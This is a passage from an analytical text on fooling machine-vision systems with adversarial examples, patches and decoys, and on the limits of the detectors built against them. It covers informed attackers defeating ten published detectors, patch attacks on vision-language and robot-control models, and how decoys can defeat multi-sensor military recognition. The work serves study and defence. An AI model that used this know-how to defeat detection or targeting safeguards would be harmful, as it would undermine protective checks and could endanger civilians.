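The scores also produce false alarms, some of them on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and low confidence is appropriate. Li and colleagues found that confidence and similar scores separated these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A military counterpart might be an image of a truck parked half behind a car, which the software could flag as unfamiliar despite training on thousands of images of each.

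Truly new objects, like the beet harvester, are usually innocent too. Suppose a system examines a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, of which 9,800 are familiar, 190 show innocent new objects and 10 show deceptions. If it flags 5% of the familiar images and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, it raises 490 + 114 + 6 = 610 flags, of which about 1% are for deceptions. A perfect novelty method would still raise 200 flags, 190 of them for innocent objects.

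A deceiver can exploit this as well. The attack on familiar images in the HALO experiment made ordinary photographs look strange, and in the field an enemy might do something similar by hanging odd-looking sheets on civilian vehicles. Operators who treat every flag as a sign of hostility could then fire on civilians, and those who learn to ignore the flags would lose whatever protection the score offered.

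## Detectors built to catch adversarial examples

A novelty score measures how unusual an input is, whatever the cause. Some researchers have tried to build a narrower tool, a deception detector that catches only adversarial examples. Training examples should be easier to get for this, because engineers can make as many adversarial examples as they need but have few labelled images of enemy decoys. However, an attacker who studies the detector can also make new adversarial examples.

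### Three designs

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the classifier as usual, then made a copy of every training image, altered to fool it. The second network took features from a middle layer of the classifier and learned to output the probability that an image was an altered copy. They left the classifier unchanged.

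The second network detected alterations that people could hardly see. For every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, the second network distinguished originals from altered copies more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also detected some attacks it had not been trained on, although training on weak attacks did not prepare it for stronger ones.

Other methods use statistical tests to check whether an image's features resemble those of ordinary images in the class that the classifier chose. Many of these tests need no examples of attacks. Lee and colleagues proposed using Mahalanobis distance to detect both adversarial examples and unfamiliar objects. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) applies a related test to the classifier's output. It compresses the image slightly, classifies it again and flags it if the confidences change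 a lot, because compression often disrupts calculated alterations.

An adversarial patch covers only part of an image, so software can try to find and remove it. One network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, the software paints over them, and the object detector runs on what is left. Besides flagging an attack, this can recover the object the patch was hiding. If a pedestrian has a patch on their shirt, their head, arms and legs are still visible, so the object detector may find them once the patch is gone.

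### Ten methods and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector was in use. The second knew how the detector worked and how it had been trained, but had to practise on a copy trained on different images. The third knew everything, including the detector's parameters. All ten methods failed against the third attacker, and six did much worse than expected even against the first. The table shows four of the ten.

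| Method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples (handwritten digits) | Caught 98.5% | Every attack succeeded |
| Second network on the classifier's features (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images | The attack defeated it completely |
| Density of similar training images (CIFAR-10) | Useless: 80% of altered images scored as more typical than the originals | No special attack needed |
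| Repeated classification with random parts of the network switched off (CIFAR-10) | Caught 95% | Attacks succeeded, but needed changes about five times as large |

The second network is Metzen and colleagues' method. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it caught 99% of simple attacks. The 81% in the table is for a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it. If 10 images in 10,000 were adversarial, a detector with that 81% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of about 28% would correctly flag about 8 images and wrongly flag about 2,800.

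Metzen and colleagues had found the weakness themselves. The second network's accuracy fell almost to chance against an attacker who took that network into account. They retrained it on such attacks, and its accuracy rose back above 70%. Carlini and Wagner attacked a version without this retraining, so they did not refute the 70% figure, but it is a modest score on a test where guessing gets 50%.

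Another of the ten methods, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on statistical patterns found in adversarial examples made from handwritten digits but almost absent from the originals. Carlini and Wagner traced this shortcut to the border of the image. The border is nearly always blank in that data set, but the attacks had slightly changed some of its pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the borders are not blank, and even on digits an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

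The method that held up best switches off random parts of the network on each run and checks whether the image's label changes, which should happen more often with adversarial examples than with natural images. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the method still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced this failure to how they had set up the attack, not to the strength of the defence, and a better attack succeeded 98% of the time.

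In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Only adaptive tests give much evidence about how a deception detector will perform against a capable opponent, and that evidence is only as good as the attack. Many papers don't include one. Kantaros and colleagues put attackers who know the method outside the scope of *VisionGuard*, apart from some preliminary tests in which they varied the compression at random. Its AUROC of up to 0.96 on handwritten digits is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an army that has studied it.

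Keeping a detector's parameters secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner developed attacks on a copy of the extra-class detector, trained on the other half of the digits, and 98% of them still worked on the original. They knew the type of defence and had data as good as the defender's, but a real attacker might have neither.

### Why flagging is nearly as hard as classifying

The failure of ten detection methods doesn't prove that the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that it will work.

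The theorem concerns a classifier with a deception detector attached, called a guarded classifier here, which either labels or rejects each input. A guarded classifier is reliable on an image up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A plain classifier can't reject inputs, so it is reliable up to a given distance only if it labels every version within that distance correctly.

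Tramèr proves that if a guarded classifier is reliable up to ε on a certain share of images, it can be turned into a plain classifier that is reliable up to ε/2 on at least the same share. The plain classifier's accuracy on unaltered images is at least as high too. It works as follows:

1. Run the guarded classifier on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that it accepts, and output the label of that.
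3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an image is a single number and distance is the difference between two numbers. A picture of a truck is 10, and ε is 4. The guarded classifier outputs "truck" from 9 to 11, rejects everything else between 6 and 14, and outputs "bush" outside that range. It is therefore reliable on this picture up to a distance of 4.

An attacker now moves the picture by ε/2, from 10 to 12. The guarded classifier rejects 12, so the plain classifier searches from 10 to 14 for a number that the guarded classifier accepts. There is at least one, because the guarded classifier accepts the original picture, 10. Every number in the range is within 4 of the original, so any accepted number is labelled "truck", not "bush".

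The general proof replaces these numbers with the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let x be the original image, x̂ the attacker's version and x′ the accepted image that the search finds. Then

dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, x̂) + dist(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The guarded classifier is reliable on x up to ε, so it must either label x′ correctly or reject it. It accepted x′, so the label is correct. If it accepted x̂ at the start, that label is also correct, because x̂ is even closer to x. The plain classifier never has to guess on such an image, because the search can always reach x itself.

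The example also shows why the distance has to be halved. If the attacker could move the picture to 13, the search would run from 11 to 15 and might return "bush" from 14.5. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every binary digit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, but can correct only one.

The theorem also has a converse. Given a plain classifier that is reliable up to ε/2, one can build a guarded classifier that is reliable up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Suppose ε is 4, the plain classifier correctly answers "truck" from 8 to 12, and the attacker moves the picture from 10 to 14. Since 12 is within 2 of 14, the guarded classifier will reject the input if the plain classifier calls 14 a bush. The drawback is that it also rejects unaltered pictures near a boundary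 between classes.

### Using the theorem as a check

The plain classifier would take far too long to run in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may change by up to 4 brightness levels in either direction, the search must cover 9^3072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. But building it requires no training data beyond what the guarded classifier used, and Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers.

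Their lower bound on the number of training examples therefore also applies to deception detectors. In their model, the bound grows with the square of the distance ε, so halving ε divides the bound by four. A classifier with a detector might need only a quarter as many examples as one without, against the same attacks, but the number needed grows just as fast with the number of pixels. On this reasoning, adding a deception detector does little to solve the problem of limited data.

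Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published defences. Where a paper did not report reliability directly, Tramèr calculated it by subtracting the rates of false alarms, misses and ordinary classifier error from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a plain classifier far better than any yet built. Lee and colleagues' results, for example, implied one that would label at least 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by 10 levels out of 255. The best known classifier labelled 59% correctly. Another defence's results implied 75%, compared with a best known figure of 30%.

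One method was claimed to detect changes to handwritten digits even when the changes were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one digit into another, leaving nothing false to detect.

A defence that fails the check might still be a real breakthrough, but its authors should then also report a way to build a much better classifier, and none did. The likelier explanation is that most of the defences had been tested only against fixed attacks. Stronger attacks later broke many of the 14. The two defences that passed the check had claimed less than the best classifiers already achieved, so passing is not evidence that they work.

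How demanding the check is depends on how good robust classifiers have become. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests them all with the same set of strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model labels 75.3% of images correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% in 2018 and Carmon and colleagues 62.5% a year later, though under different attacks. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in that category average 53%. On ImageNet, which is closer to real photography, 30 models average 47% against changes half as large.

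Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. The best one labels 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomised defence that reaches 76.6% against changes of the same size, compared with 71.3% for earlier randomised defences. The test was different from RobustBench's, and Tramèr warns that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate. The 60% that Carlini and Wagner first measured is an example of this difficulty. Whether or not the new result is counted, the best figure is about three in four. If someone claimed that a new deception detector was reliable on 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 16 levels, that would imply a classifier that gets 90% right at 8 levels, so the claim would deserve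 close scrutiny.

### What the theorem leaves open

A fast and reliable deception detector could exist even if no fast and reliable classifier does, because the theorem shows only that such a detector can be turned into a slow classifier. Tramèr knows of no method that gains robustness by spending more computing time on each image, but nobody has ruled one out.

The theorem also covers only alterations whose size obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of a patch does not. Suppose one alteration puts a small patch in the top left corner of an image and a second adds another in the bottom right. A single patch that made both changes would have to span the whole image, so it would be larger than the two small patches combined, which violates the inequality the proof relies on. An inflatable tank fits the theorem's assumptions even less, because it isn't a small alteration of anything.

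Extra sensors make the theorem matter less in practice, though they don't contradict it. If a radar covers the same scene and the attacker can change only the camera image, detecting an attack is still about as hard as classifying correctly, but both tasks may be much easier than with the camera alone. A classifier that also uses the radar image could be far more reliable than the classifiers in Tramèr's audit, which each had only a single image.

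### Patches, familiar and new

The theorem does not cover patches, so only experiments can show how well methods for finding them work. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 11 object detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They scored each combination out of 100 by its average precision in detecting people.

Without a defence, patches meant to hide people reduced the average score to 31. The best three defences raised it to about 76, and the weakest to 56. One of the best three took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video, but another was among the fastest. The method best at locating patches was not the best at restoring detection, so a high score for locating patches can be misleading.

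In this comparison, the attackers had designed each patch against an object detector but not against the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who also adapted to the defence could substantially bypass it. Defences that used complex or random models held up relatively well, much as randomness had in 2017. The team also printed 30 patches and filmed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera almost directly, which is how a patch on a roof would appear to a drone overhead.

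In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) examined how well a defender can detect a patch it has not seen before. They pasted ten existing patches onto photographs from two public collections and used a network trained on ordinary images to turn each photograph into features. They then trained a simple classifier on those features to distinguish photographs with one particular patch from clean ones. They tested the classifier on new photographs with the same patch, and separately on photographs with the other nine.

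| Features from | Same patch as in training | The nine other patches |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an older network design | About 99% correct | 57% to 80%, depending on the training patch |
| ViT, a newer design called a vision transformer | 94% to 99% | 73% to 86%, with averages of 77% and 80% on the two collections |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The features that worked best on the familiar patch did worse on new ones, so a defender would have been wrong to choose a method by its score on known patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high scores "can provide a false sense of security". Some training patches also prepared the classifier for the other nine much better than others did, and a defender can't know in advance which patch will resemble the enemy's.

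The test was not adaptive, meaning that none of the patches was made to avoid this defence. The 77% and 80% therefore apply to an opponent who uses a new patch without knowing that anyone is looking for patches. A more capable opponent would presumably do better.

### Vision-language models and robots

Newer perception systems often use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and answers in text. If asked to find a person, it can give the coordinates of a box around the person. Such models learn from far more varied material than a classifier that distinguishes ten vehicle types, which might make them harder to fool.

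Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared five compact vision-language models with six object detectors. They designed a patch for each model using full knowledge of its parameters, then pasted it digitally onto the middle of a person in 331 photographs. Because covering part of a person can itself make a model miss them, they counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. The table shows the most and least vulnerable model of each kind, plus one more, with failures as percentages of those photographs.

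| Model | Kind | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Object detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO-World | Object detector | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

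The ranges overlap so much that a model's type is a poor predictor of how easily a patch will fool it. How a model fails depends largely on its output format. InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a marker indicating that a box will follow, and an attack that suppresses the marker removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so it always produced a box, but sometimes in the wrong place.

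Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because later software can detect that a box is missing. This holds for a robot told to follow a particular person, but a drone searching a forest for trucks should also report no box when there is no truck. A missing box therefore conceals a target from a searching system better than a misplaced one does.

The best result, MiniCPM-V 4.6's failure rate of 9.2%, rose to as much as 42.7% when the researchers reworded the request and kept the same patch. They did not print the patches, so failure rates may be lower outdoors, as they were for the Jeep in the desert. They also tested no deception detector, so although the attacker knew each model completely, there was no defence to adapt to.

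Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, built a defence into vision-language-action models, which control robots. These models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and output movements. The researchers separated the model's internal activity into features and found one that rose and fell with the presence of a patch. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the internal activity, to recognise when a patch was in view. Whenever the probe flagged a patch, the software partly suppressed the feature linked to it.

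The probe detected deception well, but the robot benefited much less. In 500 simulated runs per setting with the model π0.5, the probe caught 82% to 85% of the frames that contained a patch and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the others. Without an attack, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks. When the patch appeared ten times during a run, success fell to 26.0%, and the defence raised it only to 32.4%. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence reduced success from 12.4% to 9.0%. On a smaller model, SmolVLA, the defence raised success under attack by at most 1.4 percentage points and lowered it by almost five points when there was no attack.

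Detecting a patch in an image does not reveal what is behind the patch. A laboratory robot, or a surveillance drone with time to spare, could still stop and call for help when the probe flags an image, which would make the probe more useful than these success rates suggest.

The probe also did not reliably detect patches other than the one it was trained on. It flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a plain white patch and 2% with a black one. An ordinary picture of a robot gripper, not designed to fool the model, reduced success more than the calculated patch did, cutting it to 4.4% when the picture appeared ten times. After Horiba and colleagues trained a separate probe on the gripper picture, the defence restored success to 33.6%. They did not test an attacker who knew about the probe and tried to avoid it.

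### Whether broad pretraining makes up for narrow data

A developer with a few thousand labelled images of vehicles might start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Kumar and Agarwal's results offer some support for this approach, since the vision transformer's features worked better on new patches. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the advantage to the network's design, but the two networks also differ in training, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

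The evidence on small calculated alterations is less encouraging. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) reviewed eight papers on CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of examples to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify objects it was never specifically trained to recognise, but changing each pixel by no more than one brightness level out of 255 is enough to overturn its answers. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers withstand changes eight times as large on three images in four.

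Engineers can train CLIP to resist such changes, but in one experiment this damaged the broad knowledge that made the model attractive. When researchers trained it on adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs, it became more robust on ImageNet, but its accuracy on 15 other collections collapsed. Later methods keep the retrained model close to the original and lose less accuracy, according to Xu and Sun, though a trade-off with robustness remains. A military developer would face the same difficulty with less data, because robust training on a narrow set of vehicle images could wipe out the broad knowledge that was supposed to make up for the shortage.

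None of these studies tested the largest current models, which may do better. Compact models still matter here because a drone or robot has to carry its own computer. Broad pretraining probably helps most when a trick is merely new to the model, as Kumar and Agarwal's patches were. It helps much less against a trick designed for that particular model. Many broadly trained models are free to download, so a force that builds its perception system on one can collect far less data, but its opponent can practise deceiving the same model.

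## Telling a decoy from the real thing with one sensor or several

How well software can tell an inflatable tank from a real one depends on how much the two differ in the sensor's data, and on whether another source might contradict that data.

### The limit for one sensor

Suppose a heat sensor measures the temperature of a tank's engine cover. Real tanks give a range of readings, because some have just stopped and others have been parked for hours. Heated decoys give a range too. Let p(s) be the share of real tanks that give the reading s, and q(s) the share of decoys that do. The total variation distance between these two signatures is

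TV = ½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)|,

where the sum covers all possible readings. It is 0 if the signatures are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any test that uses only this reading, the share of decoys it catches minus the share of real tanks it wrongly flags can't exceed TV.

A test flags some readings and not others, so the gap between the share of decoys it flags and the share of real objects it flags is the sum of q(s) − p(s) over the flagged readings. That sum is largest when the test flags every reading that is more common among decoys and no others. Since p and q each add up to 1, the differences over all readings add up to zero, so the positive ones total ½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)|, which is TV. Flagging some readings at random doesn't help, because it counts only a fraction of each difference.

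Suppose 20% of real tanks are cool, 30% warm and 50% hot, while 50% of decoys are cool, 30% warm and 20% hot. Flagging everything cool catches 50% of the decoys but also wrongly flags 20% of the real tanks. This gap of 30 percentage points is the largest any rule can achieve, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.3.

The limit applies however much training data or computing power the defender has. If a Gerbera's radar echo is the same as a Shahed's, TV is 0 for that radar, and any rule based on that radar alone that dismisses half of the Gerberas as decoys will also dismiss half of the Shaheds.

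The signatures usually overlap partly. Suppose both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10°C, and real tanks average 60°C while decoys average 50°C. The averages are one standard deviation apart, and TV is 0.38. If the defender accepts wrongly flagging 5% of real tanks, the best test flags everything below about 43.6°C, because the colder the reading, the more likely it came from a decoy. This test catches only 26% of the decoys. If the decoys averaged 30°C, three standard deviations below the real tanks, TV would be 0.87 and the best test would catch 91%.

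These figures are for a defender who knows both curves. A defender with plenty of images of real tanks but none of decoys doesn't know whether the decoys will be too cold or too hot, and so has to flag both extremes. If the curves are one width apart and 5% of real tanks are still wrongly flagged, that defender catches only 17% of decoys.

### What more sensors add

Now add a camera and a radar, each of which also separates decoys from real tanks by one width. If the three sensors' chance variations are independent, the defender can express each reading in widths and add the three together. The average difference between tanks and decoys triples, but the variation in the total grows only by a factor of √3, so the combined separation is 3/√3, or about 1.73 widths. In general, separations add as squares:

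D² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

However, sensors' errors are often correlated. Fog weakens both a camera's image and a heat sensor's, and a net may hide a tank's outline from the camera and its engine from the heat sensor. If n sensors each have a separation of one width and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, the combined separation D is given by D² = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, D stays below √2 widths however many sensors the defender adds.

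A sensor also doesn't help distinguish a decoy from a real tank if the decoy exactly copies the signature it measures. The table shows the best possible result when the defender wrongly flags 5% of real tanks as decoys.

| Sensors and decoy | Combined separation, in widths | Decoys caught |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1.00 | 26% |
| Three independent sensors | 1.73 | 53% |
| Nine independent sensors | 3.00 | 91% |
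| Three sensors with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.22 | 34% |
| Any number of sensors with a correlation of 0.5 | at most 1.41 | at most 41% |
| Three independent sensors, decoy copies one signature | 1.41 | 41% |
| Three independent sensors, decoy copies two signatures | 1.00 | 26% |
| Three independent sensors, decoy copies all three | 0 | 5% |

Limited data also makes combining sensors less effective. A defender with no examples of decoys can still use the Mahalanobis distance, a score for unfamiliar inputs, to measure how far an object lies from the average real tank across three independent sensors. This catches about 27% of the decoys, roughly half of what a defender who knew the signatures of both the real tank and the decoy could catch.

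Correlation between sensor readings can also help the defender, because a decoy may fail to copy it. Suppose half of all real tanks have their engines running, so they are hot and their hulls vibrate, while the other half are cold and still. An enemy builds decoys with a heater and a vibrating motor, and switches each on independently half the time. Neither a heat sensor nor a radar that measures vibration can distinguish tanks from decoys alone, since half of each are hot and half of each vibrate. Together, the sensors expose the half of the decoys that are hot but still or cold but vibrating, without flagging any real tanks. The TV is 0 for each sensor alone and 0.5 for the pair.

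A defender could learn how the two readings normally go together from real tanks alone, provided the training data includes both readings, taken from the same tank at the same time. A deceiver who finds out about this check could wire the decoy's heater and motor to one switch so that they turn on together.

### Jones's dilemma

R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, had reached a similar conclusion from experience. The military literature calls it Jones's dilemma or Jones's lemma. It holds that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, but that, within limits, it becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of those channels.

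Fuchs and Khargonekar, in *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, turned this into a game with a price for each channel. A drug trafficker hides a stock either in a community centre or in a warehouse, and the police can raid only one of them. Several informants tell the police where the drugs are, but the trafficker can pay any of them to lie. Both sides know all this. The police want a high score and the trafficker wants a low one:

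| | Police raid the centre | Police raid the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the centre | 4 | 3 |
| Drugs in the warehouse | 1 | 5 |

With no informants, both sides do best by choosing partly at random, and the police score 3.4 on average. If the informants are always right and nobody can bribe them, the trafficker's safest choice is the centre, and the police score 4.

Bribery changes the result if it is cheap enough. The trafficker uses the centre four times in five. The rest of the time, the trafficker sends the drugs to the warehouse and bribes every informant to name the centre. The police then hear every informant name the centre every time, so they learn nothing from the reports. This is worthwhile for the trafficker as long as bribing all the informants costs no more than 3 points. At 2 points each, it is worth bribing a single informant but not five. At 0.01 points each, the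 trafficker can bribe all 25 informants for a quarter of a point, and the police average falls to 3.45, barely better than with no informants.

For a decoy, the bribe corresponds to the cost of imitating one more signature. Heaters and metal reflectors are cheap, so a second or third sensor may add little if it measures something they can imitate. Convincing radio traffic, fresh tracks and a crew who come and go cost more. Fuchs and Khargonekar assume that the trafficker completely controls a bribed informant, which is harsher than most real cases, since a heater rarely reproduces a tank's heat pattern exactly. But the game shows why counting sensors is a poor way to judge a system's resistance to decoys.

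### Combining camera, radar and radio intercepts

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues expect an armed force that combines cameras, radar and intercepted radio to defeat most adversarial examples, because current attacks work on one kind of sensor. A printed patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar image or a radio intercept. A bright reflector that confuses the radar may prompt the defender to send a camera.

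The simplest way to combine data from several sensors is a majority vote, but Zhang and colleagues use the Tempe crash to show how this can fail. They interpret the crash as a case where two of the Uber car's three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. An object that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for the others, especially when similar neural networks process all the data.

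Voting also discards information, because a strong reading counts no more than a marginal one. In the example of three independent sensors, where the average readings for decoys and real tanks are one width apart on each sensor, a majority vote catches at most 44% of decoys when 5% of real tanks are wrongly flagged. Adding the readings catches 53%. Under majority voting, a decoy that reliably fools two of the three sensors passes as real, whatever the third reads.

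Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software instead keep an internal list of the objects in the scene. When a sensor detects something, the software should first try to match it to an object on the list, even if the new label differs from the old one. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Zhang and colleagues cite the NTSB as reporting that the updated system would have prevented the crash.

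Such a list would also show disagreements between sensors that a vote hides. If the camera has labelled an object a tank for ten minutes while the heat sensor has found nothing warm and nobody has intercepted a radio signal, an analyst can see all three facts together. But the RAND study didn't test a combined system, and it examined only hiding. Its argument for combining sensors is based on reasoning and on a crash that didn't involve deception. Against decoys, the advantage of combining sensors depends on how many of the three signatures the enemy can copy.

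More recently, *MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a network for anti-ship missiles that combines radar, infrared and intercepted emissions to recognise ships among decoys. The network scored 0.853 on an index that mixes recognition, resistance to jamming and speed, well ahead of the comparison networks. That single score doesn't show how often the network mistook a decoy for a ship, or how it would perform against a decoy built to match all three sources.

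### Making real signals look fake

The table of sensors holds only if real tanks keep looking like real tanks. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that the deceiver also controls how the real ones look. Software that looks for subtle flaws in fakes needs a reliable model of genuine signals, and an adversary can corrupt that model by planting artificial flaws in its own genuine signals. The crew that used loose fabric and false seams to make its tank look like an inflatable was using the same trick on a small scale.

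The effect on the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the enemy makes a share λ of its real tanks give exactly the decoys' signature. The signature of real tanks becomes (1 − λ)p + λq, and its difference from q is

q − [(1 − λ)p + λq] = (1 − λ)(q − p).

Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so TV does too. If half of the real tanks imitate decoys, the limit halves for any number of sensors, as long as the imitation covers all of them. A test that catches every decoy would then have to dismiss half of the real tanks, even if the sensors could perfectly separate ordinary tanks from decoys.

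An army may find it easier to make a tank look fake than to make a balloon look like a tank, since a tank can carry fabric, plates and transmitters. But it would have to disguise many tanks against every sensor, and the disguises could interfere with using them. Mixing flaws into radio traffic is probably cheaper, which may be why Geist and Blumenthal chose signals as their example.

They also doubt that combining sensors will work as well as its supporters hope. They say the methods that match reports from many sensors to many targets do fairly well when there is little noise or clutter, but get worse quickly in harder conditions. Those methods rely on approximations that sometimes give wrong answers even with good data, and an opponent could look for such cases. They forecast, without experimental evidence, that automated planners, which they call "fog of war machines", would use an army's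 detailed knowledge of its own forces to arrange decoys, false traffic and real equipment.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews a later book in which Geist develops the argument. To combine sources of uncertain reliability, an analyst needs a theory about which ones to discount, and the data can't supply that theory, because data about reliability may be unreliable too. Adding sensors also makes the computation harder. If a radar and a camera each report ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the reports. A third sensor that also reports ten raises the number to about 13 trillion. Programs can quickly find the best match between two lists without trying every pairing, but no known method is fast in every case for three.

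Lin also explains that this may matter less in practice because the difficulty applies to the worst cases, which many battlefields may never produce. Approximate answers often take much less computation and may be good enough, as long as the assumptions behind them are right. But a deceiver can try to create the worst cases, for instance by parking decoys so close together that the software can't tell which radar echo belongs to which heat source.

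Another problem with relying on contradictions is that some deceivers want them. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, distinguish deceptions that make the target sure of something false from deceptions that leave it unsure what to believe. In 1944 the Allies threatened landings in Scandinavia, France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some of the threats were more convincing than others, but together they helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when those forces were needed in France.

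A system may correctly report that the camera and the radar disagree about 40 objects and still leave the commander with 40 places to watch. Against that kind of deception, detecting the disagreement is useful only if someone can resolve it.

### Telling aircraft from flares

Flares are among the oldest decoys designed to fool machines. A pilot releases them so that a heat-seeking missile follows a flare instead of the aircraft's engine. In August 2026, news media reported that Chinese researchers had trained a small neural network to recognise F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters by their heat, and that flares did not fool it.

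*Китайский ИИ научили узнавать F-22 и F-35 по тепловому следу* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers from the Beijing Institute of Technology, a Chinese academy for air-to-air missiles and a state laboratory collected 3,245 infrared images of several kinds of aerial target. For the F-22 and F-35, they used simulated targets. The network correctly identified 97.1% of the test images, and roughly 90% or more of the simulated stealth fighters. On a cheap chip that drew about 2.2 watts, it was 96.4% accurate and took 1.5 milliseconds per image.

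The idea behind the flare claim is sound, because an aircraft's heat image has a lasting structure, while a flare appears suddenly and fades. The network learns to use such differences. Brightness alone is a poor test, since a flare can easily be brighter than an engine. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* also reports that the researchers rely on differences between aircraft heat and flare emissions.

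Neither account gives a separate figure for flares. The 97.1% is an average over all kinds of target, so we can't tell from it how often the network mistook a flare for an aircraft. OECD's *China Develops AI for Missile Targeting of Stealth Aircraft* (2026) says the tests took place in laboratory and simulation settings. Real aircraft look different from the front and the rear, at different engine settings and in different weather. A network trained on a few thousand images of simulated targets may have learned features that real ones lack.

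The intended use is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Antipov explains that the work mainly concerned the proximity fuze, which sets off a missile's warhead when the target is close. Something else must already have found the aircraft and steered the missile to it. A fuze that recognised flares could avoid setting off the warhead beside one, but it couldn't redirect a missile that had already followed a flare away from the aircraft.

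Flares also show how a deceiver responds to each new check. Comparing two infrared wavelengths exposes a simple flare because it burns hotter than an engine. An ideal hot object at 2,000 kelvin emits about 20 times as strongly at a wavelength of 4 micrometres as at 10, while one at 900 kelvin emits only about 7 times as strongly. Making the flare larger or smaller changes its brightness but not that ratio. Manufacturers responded with flares whose mix of wavelengths resembles an aircraft's, others that fly under their own power instead of dropping away, and others that spread out to imitate its shape. A network that uses shape and timing makes a convincing flare harder to produce, just as one more honest informant raises the trafficker's costs. Finding out whether it makes this hard enough would require testing the network on flares designed to fool it.

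### Looking again

A defender with only one sensor can look at the same object more than once. The arithmetic is the same as for several sensors, so the benefit depends on how independent the errors in each look are. Suppose a drone hovers over a suspected tank and records 100 images. Each image separates decoys from tanks by one standard deviation, and the errors in any two images have a correlation of 0.9. The defender would catch 28% of decoys using all 100 images, compared with 26% using one image and 53% using three images with independent errors.

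Moving the drone is therefore more useful than letting it hover. A dummy that looks right from the road may have no back, and Zhang and colleagues note that a deceiver on the ground can't control the angle or distance from which the other side looks. As an easier substitute for a new viewpoint, they suggest enlarging and shrinking the same image and running the object detector at each size. A patch that works at one size is very unlikely to work at all of them, and if the results differ, a person can review the image. This would do much less against an inflatable tank, which is meant to look like a tank at any size.

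The classifier also has more trouble recognising real vehicles from angles its training images did not cover, as happened in Shaya's radar experiments. Two views of a real tank might then get different labels, and software that treats disagreement as a sign of deception would flag the tank as a fake.

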